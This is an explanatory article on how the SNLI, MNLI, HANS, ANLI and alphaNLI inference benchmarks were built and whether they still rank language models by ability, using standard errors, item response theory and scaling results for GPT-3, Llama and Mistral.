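# Do SNLI, MNLI, HANS and ANLI Still Separate Stronger from Weaker Language Models?

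## What is natural language inference, and how were these test sets made?

In natural language inference (NLI), a person or program reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and labels the relation between them. The label is entailment if the hypothesis is true whenever the premise is, contradiction if the two can't both be true, and neutral otherwise. Older papers call this task recognising textual entailment.

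Given the premise "Maria caught the last train home after the concert," the hypothesis "Maria travelled by rail" is labelled entailment. "Maria drove home after the concert" is labelled contradiction, and "Maria enjoyed the concert" is labelled neutral because she may have hated it. The labels follow an ordinary reader's judgment rather than strict logic. A stricter reader could call the second hypothesis neutral, since Maria could have driven the last mile from the station. Such differences in reading are one source of disputed labels in these sets.

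Researchers liked the task as a test of language understanding because it seemed to isolate that ability. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, argued that it requires little beyond a good understanding of what sentences mean, whereas translation and dialogue also involve other hard problems. Four English test sets became standard: SNLI, MNLI, HANS and ANLI. Until about 2020, a higher score on them, especially on MNLI, counted as evidence that a language model understood English better. Whether they still reliably give the stronger model the higher score depends a good deal on how people made them.

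### SNLI: captions without the photographs

Before 2015 the hand-labelled sets were small, with fewer than a thousand examples for each of the old textual entailment challenges. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, wanted enough pairs to train neural networks and a way to remove an ambiguity in the task. Suppose one sentence is "A boat sank in the Pacific" and the other is "A boat sank in the Atlantic". They contradict each other if they describe the same event, but the pair is neutral if they describe two events, and the text doesn't show which reading is right.

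Photo captions mostly avoid this problem, since everyone can assume a single scene. The premises of the Stanford NLI corpus (SNLI) come almost entirely from Flickr30k, a collection of about 160,000 captions for some 30,000 photographs. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, saw a caption without its photograph and wrote three captions of their own: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one definitely false. Because each worker wrote one caption per label, the three labels appear in nearly equal numbers. But thousands of people had to invent false sentences on demand, and their habits left clues to the label in the wording of the hypotheses.

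About 2,500 workers wrote SNLI's 570,152 pairs, and all but 20,000 of these are for training. Four more people labelled each pair in roughly a tenth of the corpus, including every development and test pair. If at least three of the five people, counting the writer, chose the same label, it became the "gold" label used to score models. All five agreed on only 58.3% of these pairs. About 2% had no majority label, and researchers normally leave them out.

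### MNLI: the same recipe, ten kinds of text

SNLI's premises are captions, which are short and concrete. Williams and her co-authors complained that SNLI rarely requires reasoning about time, belief or possibility, and that the best models were already within a few points of human accuracy on it. Their Multi-Genre NLI corpus (MNLI) kept SNLI's method of having people write three hypotheses for each premise, but took its premises from ten sources of written and spoken American English. The average premise is 22 words long, compared with 14 in SNLI.

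The 392,702 training pairs come from only five of the ten genres: fiction, government documents, articles from the magazine *Slate*, telephone conversations and travel guides. Development and test items from these five make up the "matched" section. The "mismatched" section draws on the other five, which include face-to-face conversations, fundraising letters and the report of the 9/11 Commission. This split was meant to catch models that had merely learned the style of their training text, but the two scores are nearly always close. ESIM, one of the strongest systems of 2017, got 72.3% on matched items and 72.1% on mismatched ones. The distinction loses its original purpose for a model not trained on MNLI.

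### HANS: sentences built to punish bad habits

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models trained on MNLI had picked up a lazy rule: answer "entailment" whenever the hypothesis reuses the words of the premise. The training data certainly encourage it. McCoy and his co-authors counted 2,158 MNLI training pairs in which the rule gives the right answer and 261 in which it gives the wrong one. Their test set, Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems (HANS), targets three versions of the rule, each a special case of the one before:

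- **Lexical overlap.** The premise entails any hypothesis made up of its own words. By this rule "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The doctor paid the actor."
- **Subsequence.** The premise entails any unbroken run of its words. "The doctor near the actor danced" would entail "The actor danced."
- **Constituent.** The premise entails any complete grammatical unit inside it. "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would entail "The artist slept."

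The researchers generated the HANS sentences from templates instead of having crowd workers write them. There are thirty templates, ten for each heuristic, with 1,000 examples from each. Each heuristic gives the right answer in five of its templates and the wrong answer in the other five. HANS has two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because the line between contradiction and neutral was often unclear for such pairs. For example, if the judge helped the actor, the actor may or may not have helped the judge. When a model answers with one of the usual three labels, contradiction and neutral both count as non-entailment.

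Because of this design, the overall score can mislead. A model that always follows the heuristics gets everything right on one half of HANS and everything wrong on the other, so it scores 50%, the same as random guessing. The result means little unless the two halves are reported separately, as McCoy and his co-authors did. The four models they trained on MNLI were nearly perfect on the entailment half and mostly scored below 10% on the other. People also made mistakes on HANS, with Mechanical Turk workers averaging 76% and three linguists 97%.

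### ANLI: three rounds against a model

By 2019, new test sets were becoming too easy for the best models within a year or two. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) tried to build one that would stay difficult for longer by having people test their items against a strong model as they wrote them.

For ANLI, a worker received a short passage and a target label, and wrote a hypothesis to fit that label. The model immediately predicted a label, with probabilities. If the model was right, the worker tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten in the later ones. If it was wrong, the worker explained why it might have failed, and two other people labelled the pair without a model. If both agreed with the writer, the item was kept. Otherwise a third person broke the tie, and the item was discarded if no two of these checkers agreed. Only verified items that had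 fooled the model could enter the development and test sets. In one of these items, the passage describes a German industrialist as among the first to warn the Allies of the Holocaust, and the hypothesis says he was the only person to do so. The correct label is contradiction, but the model predicted neutral.

In round 1, the model to fool was BERT-Large, a version of Google's 2018 BERT model. It had been trained on SNLI and MNLI. The passages came from Wikipedia.

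Round 2 used a stronger model, RoBERTa, which has BERT's design but was trained more thoroughly (Liu, Ott and colleagues, *RoBERTa*, 2019). Nie's team trained several versions of it on SNLI, MNLI, a set of fact-checking pairs and the data from round 1. They picked one version at random for each attempt so that workers could not learn the quirks of a single network. The passages were new but still came from Wikipedia.

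Round 3 used another group of RoBERTa models, which were also trained on the round 2 data. It added passages from news, fiction, court and debate transcripts, and how-to articles.

Workers found it harder to fool the models after round 1, in which 18.3% of the examples they wrote were verified model errors, compared with 8.1% in round 2 and 8.6% in round 3. Williams, Thrush and Kiela, in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, tagged all the development items by hand and found that 40.8% of those in round 1 depended on numbers, dates and ages, against 20.3% in round 3. This is presumably partly because the later models had trained on the earlier number puzzles, and partly because round 3 has fewer encyclopaedia entries full of dates.

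Choosing items this way distorts the ranking of models. The round 1 opponent scores zero on the round 1 test set by construction. RoBERTa beats BERT by about four points on MNLI, but on round 2 the RoBERTa models that had served as the opponent scored 19.3%, while a BERT with no adversarial training scored 28.9%. Both scores are below chance. A later model from another family should not have that particular disadvantage, though it may well make some of the same mistakes as RoBERTa.

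### A fifth set, and the numbers side by side

Bhagavatula, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) introduced a different kind of test, alphaNLI, in *Abductive Commonsense Reasoning*. A model is given the opening and ending of a very short story and must choose the more plausible of two explanations of what happened in between. The test matters here mainly because Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) later ran it alongside the other four in *Lost in Inference*.

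| Set | Source of premises | Items for scoring | Labels | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Photo captions | 10,000 development, 10,000 test | 3 | 33% |
| MNLI | Ten genres | 20,000 development, 20,000 test, each half matched and half mismatched | 3 | 33% |
| HANS | Templates | 30,000 | 2 | 50% |
| ANLI | Wikipedia, then mixed sources | 3,200 development, 3,200 test (1,000, 1,000 and 1,200 by round) | 3 | 33% |
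| alphaNLI | Five-sentence stories | 1,532 development, 3,059 test | 2 choices | 50% |

Some of the test sets have slightly unbalanced labels. Always choosing the most common label would give 34.3% accuracy on the SNLI test set and 36.5% on matched MNLI.

### Fine-tuning, GLUE and the scores that made SNLI and MNLI look finished

Until about 2020, almost everyone fine-tuned models before testing them on these sets. The researcher starts with an encoder such as BERT, a network that has already learned a lot about English by guessing hidden words in books and Wikipedia. The researcher adds a small output layer with one output per label, then trains the network on hundreds of thousands of labelled pairs, adjusting its weights until the right label tends to score highest. The model is then tested on unseen pairs. *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* (2020) describes this set-up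 for MNLI with the smaller version of BERT, and reports an average accuracy of 83.3% over three runs.

MNLI became prominent largely through *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018), a suite of nine English tasks designed to reward models with general knowledge of language. Developers uploaded their systems' predictions to a website, which scored them and ranked the systems by their average score. For MNLI, the website used labels that had never been public. Four of the nine tasks were forms of inference, and MNLI was by far the largest of these. SNLI was not one of the nine, but Wang and colleagues recommended it as extra training data. *BERT* (2018) describes MNLI as the most widely reported task in the suite, and *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), a critique of such suites, traces how GLUE became a general marker of progress for the field.

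The figures below date from 2017 to 2019, and all come from fine-tuned systems. Williams and her co-authors tested ESIM, and Nie and colleagues tested BERT and RoBERTa after training each model on SNLI and MNLI combined.

| | SNLI | MNLI, matched / mismatched |
|---|---|---|
| ESIM (2017) | 86.7% | 72.3% / 72.1% |
| BERT (2018) | 91.3% | 86.7% / 86.4% |
| RoBERTa (2019) | 92.6% | 90.8% / 90.6% |
| People | 89.0% (single annotators) | 92.0% / 92.8% (majority of five) |

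On SNLI, models had surpassed individual annotators, whose labels matched the gold label 89.0% of the time even though their own votes had helped decide it. The human figure for MNLI comes from Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, who gave crowd workers brief instructions and 20 practice examples and took the majority answer of five people per item. In two years, the gap between the best fine-tuned model and the human figure on MNLI had shrunk from twenty points to one or two.

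The human figure is too imprecise to support a comparison of one or two points. Nangia and Bowman's sample was at most 500 items, so sampling error alone could move the figure by about two points either way, and they called it a conservative estimate. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) later argued more broadly that the human baselines on such benchmarks are unreliable. Even without an exact ceiling, it was clear that little room remained, and the GLUE team was already working on a harder suite, *SuperGLUE* (2019).

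### Prompting

The other way to test a model is to prompt it without changing its weights. The researcher describes the task in words, adds the premise and the hypothesis, and checks the model's answer. The test is called zero-shot if the prompt contains no solved examples and few-shot if it contains a few. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, end their instruction by asking for a one-word answer, "entailment, neutral, or contradiction". For the models they run themselves, they take whichever of the three words the model assigns the highest probability. Madaan and colleagues present the labels as a multiple-choice question and compare the probabilities of the letters.

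The field moved this way for several reasons. Fine-tuning needs a large labelled set for every task and works poorly with less data. Nangia and Bowman found that BERT's matched MNLI score fell from 86.7% to 76.4% with 5,000 training examples and to 61.8% with 500. The larger models released from 2020 on could attempt a task from a description alone, which is also how the public uses them, and outsiders often cannot retrain a model that runs on a company's servers. As the field changed, developers mostly stopped reporting results on the old sets. OpenAI's researchers reported ANLI when they introduced GPT-3 in 2020, but four years later Madaan and colleagues knew of no other release paper for a large language model that included an NLI set. Researchers still fine-tune small models. For example, in *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?*, Boufouss, Pommeret and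 colleagues (2026) train a 0.8-billion-parameter model on SNLI and ANLI.

A fine-tuned score and a prompted score on the same items therefore measure different things. The fine-tuned model has seen hundreds of thousands of examples showing where MNLI's workers drew the line between neutral and contradiction, while the prompted model has to guess that line from a sentence or two of instructions. Nangia and Bowman's crowd workers were in much the same position as the prompted model, and they did clearly worse than BERT on one GLUE task, judging whether two questions from the website Quora have the same meaning. The two researchers said they had struggled to write short instructions that matched the labels.

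## How do we measure whether a test separates models?

Fine-tuned or prompted, a model ends up with one accuracy figure per test, and that figure is partly luck. Another 1,200 items written by the same people under the same rules would have given a slightly different one. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items of a test as a random draw from an imaginary, much larger pool of similar questions. We want to know the model's accuracy on the whole pool, but we only see its accuracy on the draw. The standard error is the typical distance between the two. If every answer is simply right or wrong, it is

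SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the accuracy as a fraction and n the number of items.

A score of 60% on the test set of ANLI's third round, which has 1,200 items, has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 1,200) = 0.014, or 1.4 percentage points. A score of 89% on the matched development section of MNLI, where 9,815 items have a majority label, has a standard error of √(0.89 × 0.11 / 9,815) = 0.003, or 0.3 points. Most of the difference comes from the number of items. The rest comes from p(1 − p), which shrinks as the accuracy p approaches 100%. About 95% of the time the true accuracy lies within two standard errors of the observed one, so the ANLI score could easily be off by nearly three points in either direction and the MNLI score by little more than half a point.

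### The smallest gap a set can detect

If two models answered separate samples of items, the standard error of the gap between their scores is √(SE₁² + SE₂²), which for two similar scores is √2 times the standard error of one. This is 2.0 points for ANLI's third round and 0.45 for MNLI. By the usual convention, a gap is statistically significant if it exceeds 1.96 times this figure, or about 3.9 points on the ANLI round and 0.9 on MNLI.

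That definition of "detectable" is too generous. If one model really is 3.9 points better, the observed gap will fall below 3.9 half the time by chance, and the experiment will miss the difference. Statisticians call this problem low power, and *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) brought it to the attention of language researchers. Power is the probability that an experiment will detect a difference that exists, and the usual minimum is 80%. Reaching it takes a true gap of 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors, which is 5.6 points on ANLI's third round and 1.3 on MNLI.

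When two models answer the same items, we can compare them more precisely by looking at their results item by item. Suppose one gets 720 of the 1,200 ANLI items right (60%) and the other gets 756 (63%). If we treat these as two separate scores, the three-point gap is only 1.5 standard errors, which is not significant at the 5% level. But suppose both models are right on 594 items and both are wrong on 318. Those 912 items don't show which model is better. Of the remaining 288, only the stronger model is right on 162 and only the weaker one on 126. If the models were equally good, we would expect about 144 each. McNemar's test, the standard test for such pairs, squares the difference between the two counts and divides by their sum, which gives 36² / 288 = 4.5. This is above 3.84, the cut-off for significance at the 5% level, so the paired test finds the gap significant.

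Pairing helps because models tend to miss the same items. A sample with many hard items lowers both scores, and this shared sampling error drops out when we subtract one score from the other. The more the two models' mistakes overlap, the smaller the gap a paired test can detect.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models on many tests and found, as a rule of thumb, that the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as that of a single model's score. Pairing therefore removes the factor of √2. The table applies this rule to the NLI sets, with round accuracies chosen for illustration. The last two columns give the smallest gap, in points, that an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting.

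| Set | Items | Assumed accuracy | Standard error | Gap, separate items | Gap, same items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI test | about 9,800 | 90% | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| MNLI matched development | 9,815 | 89% | 0.3 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| HANS | 30,000 | 70% | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| ANLI test, all rounds | 3,200 | 60% | 0.9 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| ANLI test, round 3 only | 1,200 | 60% | 1.4 | 5.6 | 4.0 |
| alphaNLI test | 3,059 | 80% | 0.7 | 2.9 | 2.0 |

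The rule of thumb looks slightly pessimistic for MNLI, presumably because models that are right more than 90% of the time agree on nearly every item. Card and colleagues estimated from the predictions of ten strong fine-tuned models that the matched test section could detect a gap of 0.67 points. The published improvements they collected on that section averaged 0.97 points, so in 2020 MNLI was still large enough to detect a typical improvement. GLUE's smallest inference task, with 147 items, was too small, because the average claimed improvement was 1.7 points and the smallest detectable gap was about 5.3.

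The HANS row greatly understates the uncertainty, because the formula assumes that the items are independent and HANS builds its 30,000 sentence pairs from only thirty templates. A model that mishandles one passive sentence about a doctor and an actor will probably mishandle most of the other 999 built the same way. When items come in clusters, Miller recommends a corrected standard error that accounts for the correlation within each cluster. On one reading-comprehension test with several questions per passage, the correction tripled the standard error. In the worst case for HANS, where a model gets every template entirely right or entirely wrong, there are effectively only thirty observations, and the standard error at 70% accuracy is 8.4 points instead of 0.3. SNLI, MNLI and ANLI also have clusters, since several hypotheses can share a premise, but these are small.

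Reasoning models add a further source of error. They usually pick their words partly at random, so the same model can answer an item correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Averaging several runs reduces this error but not the error due to the choice of items. In Miller's example, where item difficulty is spread evenly, averaging two runs cuts the total variance by a third and averaging four cuts it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. In Wang's example, a coding test of 164 questions, the detectable gap falls from 11 points to 8 with pairing, and to between 2 and 4 with both pairing and averaging. Researchers can avoid this randomness by reading off the probability of each label in a single step, because the same prompt then always gives the same score.

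### Item response theory

Standard errors weight every item equally, though some items separate models far better than others. Pall (2026), in *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, ran twelve models on 406 questions about Indian financial regulation. All twelve gave the same result on 148 of them, so those questions made the test longer without separating any two models.

Item response theory, which psychologists developed for school and aptitude tests, describes each item by how the chance of a correct answer rises with ability. In the three-parameter version, the probability that a test-taker of ability θ gets an item right is

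P(θ) = γ + (1 − γ) / (1 + e^(−α(θ − β)))

The difficulty β is the ability at which the curve is steepest, and the discrimination α sets how steep it is there. The guessing parameter γ is the chance that an extremely weak test-taker gets the item right. Ability has no natural unit, so in practice researchers fix the scale so that an average test-taker is near 0 and most fall between −2 and 2.

An invented NLI item could have α = 2 and β = 1, with γ = 1/3 because there are three labels to guess from.

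| Ability θ | Chance of a correct answer | Slope of the curve |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 35% | 0.02 |
| 0 | 41% | 0.14 |
| 1 | 67% | 0.33 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.14 |
| 3 | 99% | 0.02 |

The slope is the rate at which the chance of success grows with ability. How well this item separates two models depends on their abilities. Around θ = 1 the slope is steep, so a model half a unit abler than another has a much better chance of success. The item doesn't separate two models near −1, because both are guessing, or two models near 3, because both get it right.

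To fit the theory, researchers take a grid of right and wrong answers, with a row for each item and a column for each model, and search for the abilities and item parameters that make the grid most probable. They estimate all of these together because an item counts as difficult if only able models solve it, and a model counts as able if it solves difficult items.

### What the fit showed for fine-tuned encoders

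In *Comparing Test Sets with Item Response Theory*, Vania, Htut and colleagues (2021) analyzed 29 English test sets, including SNLI, MNLI, ANLI and alphaNLI. The rest were mostly question-answering sets. They used 18 encoders: ALBERT-XXL-v2, two sizes each of RoBERTa and BERT, the multilingual XLM-R, and twelve small RoBERTa models trained on between one million and one billion words. They fine-tuned every encoder on every task and saved it at five points, after 1%, 10%, 25% and 50% of the maximum training and wherever it did best on validation data, giving 90 answers per item. They deliberately included weak and partly trained models because fitting an item response model requires both low and high performers.

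They then computed each item's locally estimated headroom, which is the slope of the item's curve at the ability of the best model, ALBERT-XXL-v2. A slightly better model should do noticeably better on the item if the slope there is steep, but not if the curve has already flattened. They used the 75th percentile of these slopes in each test set as a rough sign of whether the set has a good number of useful items.

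SNLI, MNLI and a small inference set called CommitmentBank ranked near the bottom, and Vania and colleagues described them as largely saturated. The top three were Quoref, which tests reading comprehension; MC-TACO, which tests knowledge about time; and HellaSwag, where the model picks the most likely continuation of a story. SNLI was easy even for the weakest encoders. The fully trained models with only a million words of pretraining text scored about 79% on its validation set, and RoBERTa-Large scored 92.7%.

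ANLI, by contrast, had many hard items. Vania and colleagues found that sets full of hard items do not always separate strong models from weak ones, and their validation scores for ANLI's third round are an example. The tiny models got between 32% and 34%, which is chance. BERT-Large got 43.8%, and RoBERTa-Large, the better model on nearly everything else, got 41.3%. A gap of 2.5 points on 1,200 items is within the noise, so we can say only that this round did not put RoBERTa ahead. This isn't surprising, since people had written the round's items to fool RoBERTa models.

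To check whether the method could predict anything beyond the models used to fit it, the researchers left out ALBERT, both RoBERTas and XLM-R, refitted the theory on the answers of BERT and weaker models, and computed the headroom again. The two sets of figures had a correlation of 0.955. Someone with only BERT-era models could therefore have identified nearly the same test sets as having headroom, which is decent evidence that the measure holds up for at least one generation of models.

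The result is harder to interpret for larger, prompted models. They weren't trained on how the crowd workers used the labels, as the encoders were, so they may lose points on items that were easy for the encoders. "Difficulty" here also means difficulty for these particular networks. In one of the hardest MNLI items, someone recalls that children were pushed out of adult conversation and to the side, and the hypothesis repeats this almost word for word. Few people would hesitate to choose the correct label, entailment.

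The method's estimates may also be unreliable. The 90 test-takers were 18 networks at different stages of training, so they were far from independent. According to *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026), estimates from tens or hundreds of models can be much less precise than those from the large human samples the theory was built for. Wang adds that random variation in answers makes it hard to get a reliable signal from individual items.

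The assumption of a single ability is also shaky. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) fitted item response models to 192 language models and 5,255 safety questions, and needed three underlying factors to explain 77% of the variation in ability. These problems don't cast doubt on the flat curves of SNLI and MNLI for encoders, since the raw scores show the same pattern, but they are a reason not to rely on the exact headroom of any one item.

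### Measuring spread and order directly

Newer work on large language models often skips the curves and computes summary figures from the scores. Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark²*, proposed two that bear on separation. They tried them on 11 models and 15 tests of mathematics, reasoning and knowledge, none of which is an NLI set. Their discriminability score is

DS = (σ / s̄) × √(share of model pairs more than 2 points apart)

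where σ is the standard deviation of the models' scores and s̄ their mean. They regard a value above 0.4 as good differentiation and one below 0.2 as minimal. These thresholds are rules of thumb, and the score depends heavily on which models go into it. It also suits some kinds of test better than others. A three-label test can't sensibly go below 33%, so five models spread evenly from 33% to 92%, about as wide a range as MNLI allows, would get a DS of only 0.33. The two-point margin is a fixed choice too. It is comfortably more than MNLI needs and only half of what ANLI's third round needs.

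The discriminability score ignores which model is ahead. For that, Qian and colleagues count inversions within a model family, meaning models from one developer that differ mainly in size. An inversion is a case where the larger model gets an item wrong and a smaller one gets it right. The inversion rate is the number of inversions divided by the number of comparisons, over all items and all pairs within families. They convert it to a score they call capability alignment deviation:

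CAD = e^(−12 × inversion rate)

Despite the name, a higher score is better. A test without inversions scores 1, an inversion rate of 5% gives 0.55, and a rate of 10% gives 0.30. They call a score above 0.6 (an inversion rate below about 4%) good and a score below 0.4 (a rate above about 8%) a significant quality problem. They chose the factor 12 after comparing eight values against their own criteria, and a factor of 9 did almost as well.

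Comparing models within a family makes sense because size is then a fair guide to ability, and nobody has to decide in advance whether one company's model is better than another's. But an inversion requires the larger model to fail, so the inversion rate can never exceed the larger models' error rate. If those models get 96% of a test right, the test automatically passes the 0.6 threshold, even if it no longer separates them. This limitation matters for SNLI and MNLI. By contrast, two models that guess independently among three labels produce an inversion on 22% of items (1/3 × 2/3) and a CAD of 0.07. On a very hard test, a low CAD can therefore reflect guessing as well as badly made items.

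*STEM* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) combines spread and order by multiplying the standard deviation of the scores by their correlation with the logarithm of model size. If larger models do worse, the result is negative. The measure was partly a response to the published scores of Alibaba's Qwen3 family on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where the 32-billion-parameter model got 49.5% and the 235-billion-parameter model got 47.5%. Hu and colleagues suspected that some models had memorised questions, but sampling error is a simpler explanation for this pair. The published percentages all fit a test of 198 questions, on which a score near 50% has a standard error of about 3.6 points.

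### Three requirements

Here are invented scores for one family of five models on four tests, each with several thousand three-label items.

| Model size (parameters) | Ordered test | Shuffled test | Ceiling test | Floor test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 40% | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| 3 billion | 50% | 40% | 91% | 33% |
| 9 billion | 60% | 80% | 92% | 35% |
| 27 billion | 70% | 60% | 92% | 48% |
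| 81 billion | 80% | 50% | 92% | 70% |
| Discriminability score | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.27 |
| Spread × correlation with log size | 14.1 | −2.8 | 1.0 | 12.3 |
| Pairs with the larger model more than 2 points ahead | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The ordered and shuffled tests contain the same five scores, so they have the same discriminability score. But someone choosing a model by the shuffled test would pick the 9-billion-parameter version over one nine times its size. A wide spread shows only that the models behave differently, perhaps in how they process the prompt or in which label they default to when uncertain.

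For a test to separate models, the gaps between their scores must be larger than the smallest gap detectable with that number of items, and preferably also be confirmed by a paired test. The stronger model must also score higher. Checking this takes evidence of ability from outside the test, such as size within a model family or results on other tests, and either can mislead. Finally, the scores must not be bunched at either end of the scale. The floor test has the highest discriminability score of the four, partly because the formula divides by the mean, which raises the result when scores are low, but it can't distinguish the three smallest models from one another or from guessing.

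A test set can be large enough to keep noise low and still be of little use for comparing the strongest models. With 9,800 items, a true gap of one point at 91% accuracy is detectable when both models answer the same items, so the ceiling test can show that the 9-billion-parameter model beats the 3-billion one. It cannot separate the top three models, and more items of the same kind would not help. A small set of hard items leaves plenty of room above the models' scores but has too few items to detect differences of two or three points. Averaging over ANLI's three rounds lowers the detectable gap from 4.0 points to 2.4, but it mixes items written to fool different models.

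Whether a test meets all three requirements depends on which models it is comparing. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) used item response theory and found that most of its proof tasks separated mid-tier models very well and several also worked for the top tier, but none worked well for much weaker models. An NLI set can have the opposite problem and still rank models of one to ten billion parameters correctly long after it has stopped separating the largest ones.

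## Do larger models in the same family score higher?

Larger models in the same family score higher on most of these sets, within two limits. The family must be good enough to beat guessing, and near the top the gaps between scores become hard to tell from noise. The lower limit appeared first, in 2020, when OpenAI trained eight versions of GPT-3 with between 125 million and 175 billion parameters. All eight had the same design and training text, so they differed almost only in size.

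OpenAI's researchers put 50 solved examples in the prompt before each ANLI item. The table shows the ANLI accuracies next to those for HellaSwag, the story-continuation test, where guessing gives 25%.

| Parameters | HellaSwag | ANLI round 1 | ANLI round 2 | ANLI round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 33.5% | 32.1% | 35.7% | 35.0% |
| 350 million | 43.1% | 32.5% | 33.8% | 34.4% |
| 760 million | 51.3% | 30.9% | 32.1% | 35.1% |
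| 1.3 billion | 54.9% | 32.5% | 31.4% | 36.0% |
| 2.7 billion | 62.9% | 33.5% | 32.6% | 32.7% |
| 6.7 billion | 67.3% | 33.1% | 33.3% | 33.9% |
| 13 billion | 71.3% | 33.3% | 32.6% | 34.5% |
| 175 billion | 79.3% | 36.8% | 34.0% | 40.2% |

HellaSwag scores rise with model size across all eight models, but on ANLI the seven smaller ones score at about chance. From 125 million to 13 billion parameters, the HellaSwag score more than doubles, while the ANLI round 3 score falls by half a point. The highest round 3 score among the seven, 36.0%, came from the fourth smallest model. It is two standard errors above chance, which is unremarkable for the best of 21 scores.

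The largest model scored 40.2% on round 3, which is five standard errors above chance and almost halfway from chance to 48.3%, the best fine-tuned score at the time. It beat chance by 3.5 points on round 1, a little over two standard errors, and by less than one point on round 2.

This is a floor effect, in which the weaker models differ in ability but all get the same score. The cause may have been the task's format, in which case a model could know a good deal of English and still score 33%. OpenAI's researchers noticed that GPT-3 did badly on several tasks that involve comparing two sentences. Even the largest version was at chance when asked whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, and the researchers tried a number of phrasings without finding one that worked well. On RTE, an older inference set with two labels, only the largest version was convincingly better than random.

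### Llama and Mistral

By 2024 much smaller models could do the task. Madaan and colleagues tested three sizes from each of two families: Meta's Llama 3.1, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, and Mistral's 7B, Mixtral 8x7B and Mixtral 8x22B. Each layer of a Mixtral model has eight alternative sub-networks and sends each word through two of them, so its size is harder to define than a Llama's, but the three Mistral models still have a clear order by size. All six are base models, trained to predict the next word of ordinary text but not trained further to follow instructions.

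They compared the probabilities of the answer letters on the development sections of all five sets, using only round 3 for ANLI.

Given at least one solved example in the prompt, the larger models in both families beat the smaller ones on SNLI, MNLI, HANS and ANLI. Among the Llamas, the 405B model scored highest, followed by the 70B and then the 8B. Meta trained all three on the same amount of text, so the larger models' advantage didn't come from more training data. On ANLI's third round, where a 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 had scored at about chance, the models' scores were spread out well above chance. The larger models were far ahead of a fine-tuned BERT, but none of the six passed 70%, which left room for improvement. On alphaNLI, by contrast, the 70B model nearly saturated the benchmark at around 85%.

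Madaan and colleagues plot those accuracies as curves, but they give exact figures for ChaosNLI, a collection of development items from SNLI, MNLI and alphaNLI in which 100 people relabelled each item. The scores below use the original labels. They cover the whole alphaNLI development set but only about a sixth of the SNLI and MNLI development sets, and the items in that sixth are much harder than the rest.

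| Model | SNLI subset (1,514 items) | MNLI subset (1,599 items) | alphaNLI (1,532 items) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.3% | 49.5% | 77.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 60.4% | 57.7% | 86.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 64.6% | 64.0% | 85.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 49.5% | 50.0% | 74.4% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 63.1% | 54.0% | 82.4% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 64.9% | 60.2% | 84.1% |

In nine of the table's twelve steps from one size to the next within a family, the larger model leads by more than 1.96 standard errors, even if we treat the two scores as coming from separate items. The other three are all steps to the largest model of a family. Mixtral 8x22B is 1.7 points ahead of 8x7B on both SNLI and alphaNLI, which is within the noise, and Llama 405B is 0.9 points behind the 70B model on alphaNLI, a gap of 13 items out of 1,532. That gap doesn't show that the smaller model is better, but the sixfold increase in size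 produced no detectable gain on alphaNLI.

The MNLI column is the table's best evidence that larger models still score higher, since scores in both families rise with every increase in size. But these scores cover only the hard items. The 405B model got 102 more of them right than the 70B model. If the two did equally well on the other 8,200 or so MNLI items, the 405B model would lead by only one point on the full set, about the smallest gap that a test of 9,815 items can reliably detect. The same calculation for SNLI gives 63 items and 0.6 points, which is too small to detect reliably. The real gaps on the full sets may be larger, since the bigger model probably gets more of the other items right too. Still, a fairly small group of difficult and often disputed pairs may account for most of the difference between two strong models on SNLI and MNLI.

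Each Llama also has between six and nine times as many parameters as the next smaller one, so any useful test should be able to rank them. People choosing a model usually face much closer comparisons, such as two models of about the same size from different companies, or this year's version and last year's. If a sixfold difference in size produces only a four-point gap on a test's hardest items, the test is unlikely to help much with those choices.

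### Watching two models learn

Researchers can also vary ability within a family by saving copies of one model as it trains, since a later copy, or checkpoint, should normally be better than an earlier one. Madaan and colleagues trained two models with the Llama 3 design, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 70 billion, from scratch on 2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). They ran the NLI tests on both models at intervals during training, with four solved examples in the prompt.

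The 70B model started to improve on ANLI and alphaNLI after about 250 billion tokens and passed the fine-tuned BERT after about 500 billion. The 8B model learned much more slowly and never rose above chance on SNLI, MNLI or HANS during training.

The released Llama 3.1 8B beats chance when it is given examples, and Madaan and colleagues conclude that a model of this size improves late in training. They didn't have the budget to continue their run and check. The inference is reasonable but not certain, because they trained their 8B model on their own data mix, so it is not an earlier checkpoint of the released one.

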